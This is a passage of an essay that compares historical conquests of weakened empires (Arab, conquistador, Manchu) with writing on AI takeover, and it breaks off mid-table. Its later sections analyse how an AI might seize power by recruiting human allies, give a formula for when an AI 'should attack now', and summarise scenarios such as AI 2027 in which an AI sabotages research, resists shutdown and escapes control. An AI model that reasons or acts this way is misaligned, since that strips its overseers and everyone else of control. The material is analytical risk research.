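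The Turks had an even better opportunity in 629. Ardashir III was still a child, and his most powerful general would kill him within a year. The Turks also had plenty of men. Hoyland estimates that their khagan brought 40,000 to help Heraclius, compared with only 5,000 Byzantines. At about this time, the Chinese pilgrim Xuanzang visited the khagan of the western Turks near Lake Issyk-Kul, in today's Kyrgyzstan. He described a pavilion glittering with gold ornaments and officers in embroidered silk, but rebels killed the khagan not long afterwards.

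The Turks and the Arabs attacked the Sasanian empire within about ten years of each other, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the period. The Turks attacked when the empire was probably weaker, before Yazdegerd had reunited it, and their attack ended mainly because their confederation collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the Turks came through the Caucasus, and nobody knows whether the khagan wanted to rule Persia or plunder it.

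The Arabs had their own crisis when a civil war began in 656. Armenia returned to the Byzantine side, much of north-eastern Iran threw off Arab rule, and Yazdegerd's son Peroz made enough progress in the east to strike his own coins. The emperor Constans toured the Caucasus in 659–660 and gave local princes gifts and titles. Juansher, the Albanian prince who had fought at Qadisiyya, received a piece of the relic of the cross.

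But Constans did not invade Syria. He agreed to a truce, took Mu'awiya's tribute and used the time to rebuild his defences. In 654 he had barely escaped from a sea battle off Lycia, in southern Anatolia, after which the Arabs reportedly counted 20,000 Byzantine dead. His empire needed the truce almost as much as Mu'awiya did. The civil war had ended by 661, and three years later Juansher went over to the Arabs. When a second Arab civil war broke out in 683, the Byzantines again made a truce with the Umayyads, Mu'awiya's family, who ruled from Damascus.

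### Arab attacks on other opponents

The Arabs also attacked states that had not recently fought a long war. In about 650 they sent a force south from Aswan, on Egypt's southern border, into Nubia. There is no sign that Nubia was in crisis, though it was still divided into several kingdoms. Its archers shot so fast and accurately that the attackers retreated "with many wounds and blinded eyes". The two sides then agreed that the Nubians would hand over one slave a day in return for food. In 747 a Nubian king marched into Egypt with a large army, and the Arab governor released the imprisoned head of the Egyptian church before the army reached him.

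This looks like a healthy state defeating an organised attacker, but Hoyland thinks the expedition may have been only an exploratory raid. The Arabic tradition describes two invasions, one in the early 640s and another, with siege engines, in the early 650s. Either way, Medina never sent forces on the scale of those that invaded Syria.

The Khazars, a nomadic people north of the Caucasus, were just becoming a major power when the Arabs attacked them in 655. An Arab army marched past the fortress of Darband, on the Caspian Sea, towards the Khazar base at Balanjar. The Khazars attacked the army from the front and rear, and only a few survivors escaped through the mountains. In 737 another Arab general defeated the Khazars deep inside their territory but withdrew without occupying it. The Khazars had no equivalent of Ctesiphon, so winning a battle did not give the Arabs control of the country.

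Byzantine Africa, roughly modern Tunisia and eastern Algeria, was a more promising target. Its governor, Gregory, had rebelled against Constans and was minting his own coins, so he was unlikely to get help from Constantinople. In 647 an Arab army from Egypt killed him and destroyed his forces at Sbeitla. The Arabs then accepted a payment and went home without leaving a garrison. They did not take Carthage for good until 698. A divided defender and a decisive victory were evidently not enough for a conquest when the attacker preferred payment to occupation.

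The Arabs' attacks on Constantinople fit less easily with the idea that weakness decided the outcome. In 667 Shabur, the Byzantine commander of the army in Armenia, rebelled and asked Mu'awiya for help. Mu'awiya sent troops, and when Shabur died after his horse reared under a city gate, he decided to attack Constantinople anyway. His forces reached the Asian shore opposite the city in 668. That same year an attendant murdered the emperor Constans in Sicily, and Constans's young son inherited the throne.

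The Arab fleet blockaded the city into the following year, wintering at Cyzicus, across the Sea of Marmara. The Byzantines dragged ships overland across the Gallipoli peninsula to get around the blockade. They may also have used Greek fire, a burning liquid sprayed through a metal tube. An early chronicler attributes the Arabs' retreat to hunger and disease. The evidence for the blockade's length is unusually good. In 681 an archivist found a letter from a former patriarch to the pope, still sealed. The Arab attack had prevented the patriarch from sending it for two years.

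Byzantine politics were even more unstable before the siege of Constantinople in 717–718. The throne had changed hands seven times in twenty-two years. Leo III took it in March 717, and the caliph's brother Maslama arrived that summer with a large army and fleet. But one of those emperors, Anastasius II, had repaired the walls, filled the granaries and, according to Theophanes, ordered residents to store three years' food. The Byzantines burned many of the Arab ships, the winter was severe, and the Bulgars attacked the besiegers from the Balkan side. The caliph died during the siege, and his successor recalled the army in 718.

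Spain fell a few years earlier. King Wittiza died in about 710, and a nobleman named Roderic took the throne at Toledo. Coins show that a rival king, Achila, ruled in the north-east. In 711 Tariq ibn Ziyad crossed from North Africa with a mostly Berber army, which later Arabic writers put at 7,000 to 12,000 men. He defeated and killed Roderic and took Toledo. According to a Latin chronicle written in Spain in 754, Roderic lost because rivals for the throne in his own army fled. The governor of North Africa brought more troops in 712, and within about five years of Tariq's landing the Arabs controlled most of the peninsula.

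The Visigothic kingdom had survived many disputed successions before 711. In 631, for example, a nobleman named Sisenand overthrew the king with help from a Frankish army, which got as far as Zaragoza, took its payment and went home. In 711 the succession was disputed again, but this time the invader was a neighbour that wanted to stay and could keep sending troops. If we studied only 711, we might wrongly conclude that disputed successions were enough to destroy kingdoms.

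### What the cases have in common

The table includes the conquests of 634–651 for comparison.

| Case | Defender's condition | Attacker's organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persia against Rome, 260 | Emperor captured, western provinces breaking away | Established monarchy | Plunder and captives |
| Palmyra against Rome, 270–272 | Still divided, but with a strong army in Europe | One city and its allies | Provinces taken quickly, then lost |
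| Hephthalites against Persia, 484 | King dead, army destroyed, treasury empty | Strong army, little known of its government | Tribute and eastern territory |
| Byzantium in Persia, 590–591 | Civil war | Established empire, also fighting in the Balkans | Border districts and a friendly king |
| Turks against Persia, 629 | Child king, rebellious general | Large confederation that depended on its khagan | Battle won, then the confederation collapsed |
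| Arabs against Byzantium, 634–642 | Provinces only recently regained, money short | New state able to replace its losses | Syria and Egypt conquered |
| Arabs against Persia, 636–651 | Reunited after civil war | The same state | Empire destroyed |
| Arabs against Byzantine Africa, 647 | Governor in revolt | The same state | Victory, payment and withdrawal |
| Arabs against Nubia, about 650 | No known crisis | The same state, perhaps with a small force | Repulsed, then a treaty |
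| Arabs against the Khazars, 655 | Rising power | The same state, with one expedition | Arab army destroyed |
| Byzantium and the caliphate, 656–661 | Arab civil war | Intact government, recent naval defeat | Truce and tribute |
| Arabs against Constantinople, 668–669 | Failed revolt, emperor murdered | Reunited caliphate | Blockade failed |
| Arabs against Spain, 711 | Disputed succession | Provincial army with reinforcements | Most of the peninsula conquered |
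| Arabs against Constantinople, 717–718 | Seven changes of emperor in 22 years | Caliphate at nearly its greatest extent | Siege failed |

All three lasting conquests in the table were of states with obvious recent problems. This fits the claim that weakness was necessary, but these cases hardly test it, because only the Nubians and the Khazars were clearly healthy. Neither faced an invasion as large as the one that took Syria, and both had terrain or a way of life that the Arabs found difficult. Possible counterexamples are some of the Mongols' conquests and Alexander's defeat of a Persian Empire that had reconquered Egypt about ten years earlier, although historians also disagree about how healthy those defenders were.

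The cases show more clearly that weakness alone was not enough for conquest. Defenders survived the capture of an emperor, the destruction of a royal army and several civil wars. Often the neighbour best placed to attack had its own problems or preferred tribute, so it never seriously attempted conquest. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how likely an invasion was to succeed once someone had decided to conquer a weak state.

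The table can't provide a reliable success rate, because its cases were chosen to include weak empires that survived. It also has far too few cases. If weakness really raised the chance of conquest from 8% to 32%, as in the invented figures above, a researcher would need about forty invasions of weak states and forty of strong ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The invasions would also have to be independent of one another, but several in the table involved the same armies.

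Some of the differences probably come from how hard each place was to conquer. *Causes of War*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, gives the example of an attacker who goes from being outnumbered two to one to outnumbering the defender two to one. This opens a large window if the attacker can win with slightly less than that advantage, but the defender is as safe as before if the attacker needs three to one. Constantinople's walls and fleet meant that an attacker needed an enormous advantage, so even twenty years of coups may not have opened a window there. Lower Iraq had much weaker natural defences, so a smaller change could have been enough.

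Comparing regions within one empire also helps with the question of speed. The fall of the Sasanian government opened Iraq to the Arabs within a few years, but Tabaristan, in the mountains south of the Caspian Sea, remained practically independent for about another century. In 674 an Arab governor marched there with 10,000 men, but he settled for tribute after the inhabitants killed much of his army by rolling rocks down the valley sides. Both regions experienced the same Sasanian collapse, so it cannot explain why Iraq fell so much faster than Tabaristan.

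Central government may matter more here than weakness. Tariq killed the Visigothic king and took his capital in one campaign, and most of the remaining local lords made their own terms. In North Africa, the Arabs had to deal with Byzantine towns and many Berber groups, and the conquest took about sixty years from the first invasion. A kingdom with one court could therefore fall faster than a region with no effective ruler, even if the kingdom had more soldiers.

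### Did the attackers choose their moment?

In the 1970s James Wade, a US Defense Department official, reportedly coined the term "window" for a shift in the balance of power, and in the 1980s scholars began to discuss windows as a cause of war. Van Evera uses the word for a period in which a state is losing strength relative to a rival, or soon will. Such a state has a reason to fight before its advantage disappears, while the rising state has a reason to wait. In 632 the Arabs had a reason to attack soon if they expected Persia to recover under Yazdegerd. But Medina was growing too, and if its leaders expected it to grow faster than the empires recovered, they had no need to hurry.

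Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, distinguishes opportunistic war, in which a state attacks to gain the benefits of striking first, from preemptive war, in which it attacks because it thinks the enemy is about to. Muslim tradition explains Muhammad's northern expedition of 630 by a rumour that a Byzantine army was gathering, but no such army appeared. There is also no evidence that either empire was preparing to invade Arabia in 634, so opportunism is the more plausible motive.

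Scholars disagree about how often states act on such opportunities. Richard Ned Lebow raised the question in the subtitle of *Windows of opportunity* (1984), "Do states jump through them?", and Van Evera counts him among the sceptics. In 1995 Dan Reiter found that only three of the sixty-seven wars between states since 1815 were preemptive: the First World War, the war between China and the United States in Korea, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. But preemptive wars stem from the fear of being attacked first, so his finding is little evidence of how states respond to slower changes in the balance of power.

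Van Evera thinks those slower changes have caused many wars. In 1740, for example, Frederick the Great attacked Austria partly because the death of its emperor had left it temporarily weak. Van Evera did not test whether wars are more common when windows are larger, because collecting the data would have been a huge task. Instead, he studied Germany from 1933 to 1945, Japan in 1940–1941 and the United States in 1950–1954 in detail. German and Japanese leaders said that they had to fight before their advantage disappeared, which is persuasive evidence of their motives. But because both countries went to war, their cases don't show how often leaders see an opportunity and let it pass.

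The American case is more useful for that. The United States more than tripled its military spending between 1950 and 1954 and gained a temporary advantage over the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower briefly considered starting a war while the advantage lasted, but decided against it. Van Evera explains that a war looked very destructive, and that American leaders expected the Soviets to catch up with them but not overtake them. David Kang argued in 2003 that the conditions supposed to produce preventive war had appeared in Korea several times since the 1950s without causing one. Maurice in 590 and Constans after 656 also had opportunities that they used for other purposes.

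Leaders who act on an opportunity have often misjudged it. Van Evera lists ten occasions when a government attacked to exploit a window that was imaginary or too small, including France in 1870, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. He lists only three successes: Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. He chose these examples to make an argument, so the proportion is not reliable. But even if the Arabs chose their moment, they could easily have misjudged it.

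We have no record of what Medina's leaders discussed, but people in western Arabia followed the war between the empires. The thirtieth chapter of the Qur'an, as usually read, mentions a Roman defeat in a nearby land and predicts that the Romans will win within a few years. The best evidence that anyone acted on such news comes from Iraq. According to al-Dinawari, a ninth-century historian, word spread along the frontier that the Persians had no king left and had turned to a woman, Boran. Al-Muthanna and another tribal leader then began raiding the landowners. The story reflects later prejudice against female rulers, but it fits Hoyland's view that local tribes started the raids before Medina was involved.

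The evidence is much weaker for Syria. Muhammad sent an army to Mu'ta in 629 and led another expedition north in 630, when Heraclius was at the height of his prestige. Abu Bakr sent the next invasion soon after he had subdued Arabia. These dates follow Medina's growth more closely than events in Byzantium. The evidence from Mu'awiya's later attacks is also mixed. Hoyland thinks Yazdegerd's death encouraged him to attack Constantinople in 654, since Persia was no longer a threat, but the attack of 668 began with a Byzantine revolt.

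The raiders in Iraq therefore probably timed their attacks to exploit Sasanian weakness, while the timing of the invasion of Syria seems to have depended on when Medina was ready. If so, it was partly luck that the Arabs invaded Syria only a few years after Heraclius had regained it.

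## What have writers on AI takeover drawn from rapid conquests?

Small forces have sometimes taken control of much larger societies without overwhelming superiority. This matters for AI takeover because an AI would probably start in a laboratory, with little money and no soldiers, and some people conclude that it could seize power only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. If a few hundred people with somewhat better weapons and tactics could overthrow an empire, an AI might not need overwhelming superiority either.

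In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) bases this case on three conquests of the early sixteenth century. He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group, and warns that he is not a historian.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He meant to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. On the way inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. At Tenochtitlán, the island capital, he took the emperor hostage and governed through him. A larger Spanish force then came to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, but he defeated it and recruited the survivors.

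In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a general revolt while smallpox spread through the country. When he attacked the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by the estimates Kokotajlo uses, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. So Spaniards made up about 1% of the winning army, and the two sides may have been similar in size.

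Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war in which the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. Pizarro promised peace to get a meeting with Atahualpa, then ambushed the emperor's attendants and took him prisoner. For months he gave the Incas orders through Atahualpa, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

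In 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped devise a plan to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean and control its trade. He usually had about a thousand men, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. By 1513 he had captured Goa and Malacca, far from home and against larger forces. But that year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed the plan by then.

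Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and strategy, and little knowledge of the place it is attacking. The force can even be divided, since Cortés had to fight other Spaniards and Pizarro's men later fought each other in a civil war. He infers that a small AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think.

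### Technology and experience

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for the conquests but not enough. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He suggests the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these.

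We cannot test the story of the 500 warriors, and the technological gap in the Americas may have been larger than Kokotajlo allows. Steel, horses and disciplined infantry were centuries old in Europe and Asia, but the Aztecs and Incas had neither steel nor horses and had never faced a cavalry charge. However, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history, Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and the Spaniards came close to destruction several times.

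Inexperience is a plausible part of the explanation because it would account for the emperors' worst mistakes. Atahualpa let armed strangers come near him and apparently did not expect a kidnapping. Inexperience differs from exhaustion because even a rich and united state can misjudge an enemy it has never met. It may also be brief. Within four years of Pizarro's arrival, Manco Inca's generals had learned to trap Spanish columns in mountain passes, but by then the Spaniards already held the capital.

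Byzantium and Persia had paid, recruited and fought the Arabs for centuries, so inexperience explains much less about their defeats in the 630s.

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he chose convenient examples. He had two conquerors in mind, predicted that others would exist in the same period, and then found Albuquerque. He argues that three such successes from one corner of Europe are unlikely to be luck. This is a reasonable argument against luck, but it does not solve the problem of studying only successes. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said there were no other large empires to attack.

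Other peoples, however, held out much longer. The Spaniards did not take the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. In southern Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent into the nineteenth century. Both peoples faced similar weapons, diseases and commanders, but neither had a single emperor whom an invader could capture.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had credited strategy when disease had broken the American states. If they are right, the precedent shows what can happen to a society that is already collapsing but offers little guidance about a healthy one. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

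The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, so disease cannot explain those successes. But the Aztecs then drove him out. Before he returned, smallpox reached Tenochtitlán and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, who had led the fight against the Spaniards. Cortés's lasting victory came only after the epidemic, although his native allies caught smallpox too.

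Kokotajlo's best reply is that Albuquerque won without help from plague or civil war. This shows that a small force could win many battles against larger ones without the help of disease, but not that it could have conquered an empire that way. Albuquerque wanted ports, which he could supply and reinforce by sea, and the large inland states of India did not have to use all their strength to retake them. Malacca is better evidence for Kokotajlo, since it was a state in its own right and Albuquerque captured its capital.

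Albuquerque also relied on local divisions. At Goa, a Hindu leader named Timoji urged him to attack and fought on his side. In Kokotajlo's three cases, the empires that fell had suffered epidemics. The region without an epidemic lost ports, but no empire fell there. Three cases are too few to show whether this pattern is more than a coincidence.

His other reply is that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. A conquest at odds of 10,000 to one would become a conquest at 1,000 to one, which is almost as surprising. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command breaks, its farms fail and it may hardly function as a state.

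As a rough calculation, if the Inca Empire had 10 million people, they outnumbered Pizarro's 168 soldiers by about 60,000 to one. If their power fell in proportion to their numbers, losing 90% of the population would leave odds of 6,000 to one. If the loss of coordination reduced their power by 99.9%, the odds would be only 60 to one, and better weapons could make up much of the difference.

The 90% figure is probably too high for 1532, because losses of that size accumulated over several generations and many epidemics. Kokotajlo later suggested that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests. He also pointed out that the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over their governments. But the plague was also killing Europe's neighbours, so no outsiders with resistance to the disease were in a position to invade,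 as the Spaniards were in America.

### Population or coordination?

Barnett was right to object that power does not simply follow population. The Sasanian Empire, for example, lost its coordination without losing most of its people. In 630 it still had large armies and a rich tax base, but the armies soon followed different claimants to the throne.

The Inca crisis began in a similar way, when an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s and then his chosen heir. Two of his other sons fought for the throne. In both empires, a few deaths at court may have done more political damage than thousands of deaths elsewhere. But Persia's succession failed largely because Kavad II had killed his brothers, which had nothing to do with disease. This supports Kokotajlo's view that disarray has many ordinary causes and is fairly common.

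Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757 supports him too. Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to betray the ruler of Bengal and kept much of the army out of the battle. The East India Company soon controlled Bengal, a very rich province. The Company's victory depended on a disloyal general, and disloyal generals are much more common than societies that have lost 90% of their people.

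A state can also recover its political coordination much faster than its population. Persia had one recognised king again by 632 or 633, and on Howard-Johnston's dates it launched a major counter-offensive in 637. An attacker who relies on political disorder may therefore have only a few years to act, compared with perhaps decades for one who relies on depopulation. Pizarro's timing was exceptionally good because he arrived after Atahualpa had won the civil war but before he had reconciled the losing side, so the losers were available as allies.

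But disarray does not guarantee conquest. The Turks gained nothing lasting from Persia's succession crisis, and by Hoyland's dating, the Arabs won their main battles in Persia after the crisis had ended.

### Winning people over

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror has to become a better Schelling point than the rival rulers, that is, a choice people settle on because each expects the others to choose it too. A lord may support an invader he dislikes if he thinks everyone else is about to support the invader.

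On this account, a conqueror does not have to be stronger than everybody at once, because each victory brings new allies who make the next one possible. A commenter on the talk compared this to the spread of an epidemic. Once an invader's advantage is large enough for its following to keep growing, how far it conquers depends more on how many people there are to recruit than on the size of that initial advantage.

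Suppose an invader starts with 500 followers and needs 100,000 to take the capital. It wins each fight with the same probability, and one defeat ends the attempt. The table shows how the chance of success depends on how fast its following grows.

| Growth after each victory | Victories needed | Chance of success if it wins 80% of fights | Chance of success if it wins 90% of fights |
|---|---|---|---|
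| By half | 14 | 4% | 23% |
| Doubles | 8 | 17% | 43% |
| Triples | 5 | 33% | 59% |

An invader's growth probably depends on how much people resent their present rulers and whether they expect those rulers to survive. Division among the defenders can therefore help an invader a great deal, even if the defending soldiers fight as well as ever. This is a more precise version of Kokotajlo's discarded caveat about chaos, and it applies even without a smallpox epidemic.

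The Arab conquests fit the diplomatic account well. Persian cavalrymen joined the Muslims before the battle of Qadisiyya, Syrian cities negotiated their surrender once they expected no help, and Khurrazad helped the invaders take Rayy. The new rulers kept many tax officials in their posts. In the Americas, Spaniards likewise worked through local nobles and existing tribute systems for years after the conquest, partly because they did not speak the languages. The diplomatic account also fits the long resistance of the Maya and Mapuche, among whom winning over one ruler did not make the rest obey.

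Kokotajlo applies this to AI by imagining a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to control everyone else. The advisers might need better military software and persuasion, but no fundamentally new weapon.

An AI trained on human writing would know far more about its opponents than Cortés knew about Mexico. But its opponents may also be more wary. The Tlaxcalans had no earlier experience of Spanish promises, whereas people today have discussed treacherous AI for decades and can study the systems they build, so they may be less willing to trust one that offers them an alliance. How much this would help depends on whether governments and companies act on the warning.

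### Why a conqueror might strike too early

Cortés took an enormous risk, and with slightly worse luck the Aztecs would have killed him in 1520. A later expedition would have had a better chance because European power in the Americas was growing, but another Spaniard might have led it. Cortés had also defied his governor and could expect punishment unless he returned with something valuable.

Some people warn that an AI that expects stronger rivals soon may attack before it is confident of winning, because waiting could mean losing its chance. It might also look for human allies to make an early attempt feasible. If AIs do attack early, humans might defeat the first one that tries to take over, as the Aztecs nearly defeated Cortés.

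Let *p*₀ be the AI's chance of success now, *p*₁ its chance if it waits, and *q* the chance that a rival takes over first. If every outcome except its own victory is worth nothing to it, it should attack now when:

*p*₀ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₁

An AI with a 40% chance of winning now and a 90% chance later attacks now if it thinks a rival is more than about 56% likely to get there first. If a rival's victory were worth 30% as much to the AI as its own, that threshold would rise to about 83%. Early attacks are therefore most likely when the competing systems have very different goals and cannot make a deal.

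Timing matters here for a different reason than in the exhaustion thesis. An attacker can lose its chance because another attacker is coming, even if the defender is already at full strength. There is no sign that Medina faced this pressure in the 630s, since the Turks, its most obvious rivals for Persia, were already out of contention. The argument is also only limited comfort for humans. The Aztecs expelled Cortés, but he returned within a year with more men. Similarly, a failed AI takeover would help humanity only if people used the time to prevent another.

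### Miller's analogies and the missing Arab conquests

James Miller draws on a much wider range of history. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI, he lists thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong and gives precedents for each. Under takeover, he includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, but also the Normans in England, the Manchu conquest of China and the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917. He argues that modest advantages in planning and coordination were enough for these groups to take power, and that a superintelligence would have far larger advantages.

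The argument is weaker if the defenders lost partly because they were already weakened. Miller attributes the Norman victory at Hastings in 1066 to cavalry, discipline and combined tactics, without mentioning that King Harold's army had fought a Norwegian invasion in the north less than three weeks earlier. He does mention the civil war and disease in Peru, but still concludes that a small and cognitively superior system would need only to capture a few levers of power. A larger advantage might make up for the absence of a civil war, but we can't work out from these examples how much larger it would have to be.

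The Manchu conquest of China is the closest example of a window of weakness. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing and the Ming emperor killed himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help defeat the rebels, and they stayed to rule China. Miller compares this to a government that gives an AI emergency powers during a crisis and cannot take them back. Weakness matters here because it gives the defenders a reason to invite the conqueror in.

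Miller and an essay called *al-Mamluk Takeover* both use another precedent from Islamic history, the Mamluks of Egypt. The sultans bought boys from the steppe and trained them as loyal slave soldiers, who seized power in the middle of the thirteenth century. The system resembles AI training because the rulers designed it to produce obedience. Timing mattered here too, since by Miller's account the takeover began when the sultan died during a war and his Mamluk officers controlled the army, the forts and the treasury. But the Mamluks were already inside the state, so their success is weak evidence about invasion from outside.

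Writers on AI takeover, by contrast, seem to have made almost no use of the Arab conquests of the 630s. One likely reason is that the conquests don't support the argument about small forces well. Modern estimates put the armies at Yarmouk at roughly similar sizes, and the Arabs had a state that could send reinforcements. The conquests also suggest that a conqueror may not need even the moderate technological advantage that Kokotajlo credits to the conquistadors, since Donner finds no sign that the Arabs had better weapons than the empires.

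The Arab conquests may also be closer than Cortés's conquest to some ideas about AI takeover. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who compares AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people attacking civilisation through the internet. Unlike Cortés's force, this one would be large, and its success would depend on numbers and organisation as well as cunning.

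In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the risk from AI using six reference classes, or sets of similar past events. They include the arrival of more intelligent species, the power of governments and companies, and earlier inventions, but not military conquests. The classes give a chance of human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and suggest that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans now have. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the wide ranges show how much the estimates depend on the choice of class. Adding conquest as a seventh class would first require a count of failed invasions as well as successful ones.

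## Do AI takeover scenarios assume that humanity is already weakened?

Detailed scenarios of AI takeover usually begin in an ordinary near future, with no recent war, epidemic or financial collapse. People still lose control, because they are too worried about rivals to stop developing AI, because they come to rely on it, or because the AI itself does the damage. These scenarios show how much weakness their writers think a takeover would need, but they aren't evidence of what will happen.

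### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed scenarios and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers did not intend.

OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work and wants to stop using it until they understand why. Someone leaks their memo to the press, the public is furious, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint oversight committee. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 rather than obey OpenBrain.

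Humanity is not exhausted in this scenario. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, and by the end of 2027 the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. Yet the scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. American and Chinese AIs then persuade their governments to build huge arsenals, and later propose a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs' interests. Both sides hand control to a joint system, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

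The Byzantine and Sasanian empires both lost soldiers and money in the war of 602–628. The AI race in *AI 2027* makes the Americans richer, but also unwilling to stop while they still can.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also wrote a "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the committee's decision and leaves humans in control. The defenders are equally strong in both endings until then, so the outcome depends much more on what they decide than on how strong they were beforehand.

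*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, changes two assumptions in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also reconsiders whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Both changes make the humans' position harder, because a company with a shorter lead has more to lose by pausing, and a shutdown might fail if Agent-4 can resist it.

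### An AI that does the damage itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable in the near future. Sable escapes the company's control and eventually causes a pandemic, which leaves the survivors more dependent on AI for medical treatment and labour. According to AI in Context's notes on its video version of the story, the pandemic comes in several waves, so people have little time to recover.

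Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is vulnerable before Sable acts. They describe it as "terrifyingly unprepared" for superintelligence in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's website. They suggest that governments could require DNA laboratories to screen orders for dangerous material, and that people could make the internet much more secure. Humanity has never had these protections, whereas the exhaustion thesis concerns empires that had lost strength they once had.

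According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book presents the Sable story only as one example of how a disaster might happen, with caveats that nobody can know for sure. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the book has settled the larger argument behind the story.

### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI. According to the paper, governments and companies currently have to take some account of what people want because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose that influence. This can happen without an attack because each company or government has its own reasons to use more AI.

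*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to the exhaustion thesis. In one of its pathways, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until a critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, AI displaces workers, and some of them can no longer afford basic necessities. This resembles an empire that loses taxpayers and soldiers before its decisive battle. But in this pathway the spread of AI causes the earlier losses, while the Arabs did not cause the war that weakened Byzantium and Persia.

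These gradual accounts also depend on AI progress continuing for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A financial crash or a strict law could interrupt that progress and give people time to reconsider how much they rely on AI.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, is about people who use AI to seize power, so it does not describe an AI takeover in the strict sense. It argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out that even dictators currently need other people to keep them in power. Leaders who replaced their soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need human supporters.

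Sasanian history shows how much that check can matter. Persian nobles murdered Shahrbaraz about forty days after he took the throne, and few people seem to have defended Khosrow II when his nobles turned on him. An AI army could protect a ruler whom everyone else had abandoned, but he would have to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup that relied on AI in this way would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI.

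### Where the weakness comes from

| Scenario | Defenders' condition at the start | Main source of weakness | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Prosperous and able to shut the AI down | Rivalry between companies and states, then the AI itself | OpenBrain continues because "DeepCent is just two months behind" |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Similar to the real AI industry in early 2026 | Rivalry between companies | Both competitors "lag only one month behind" |
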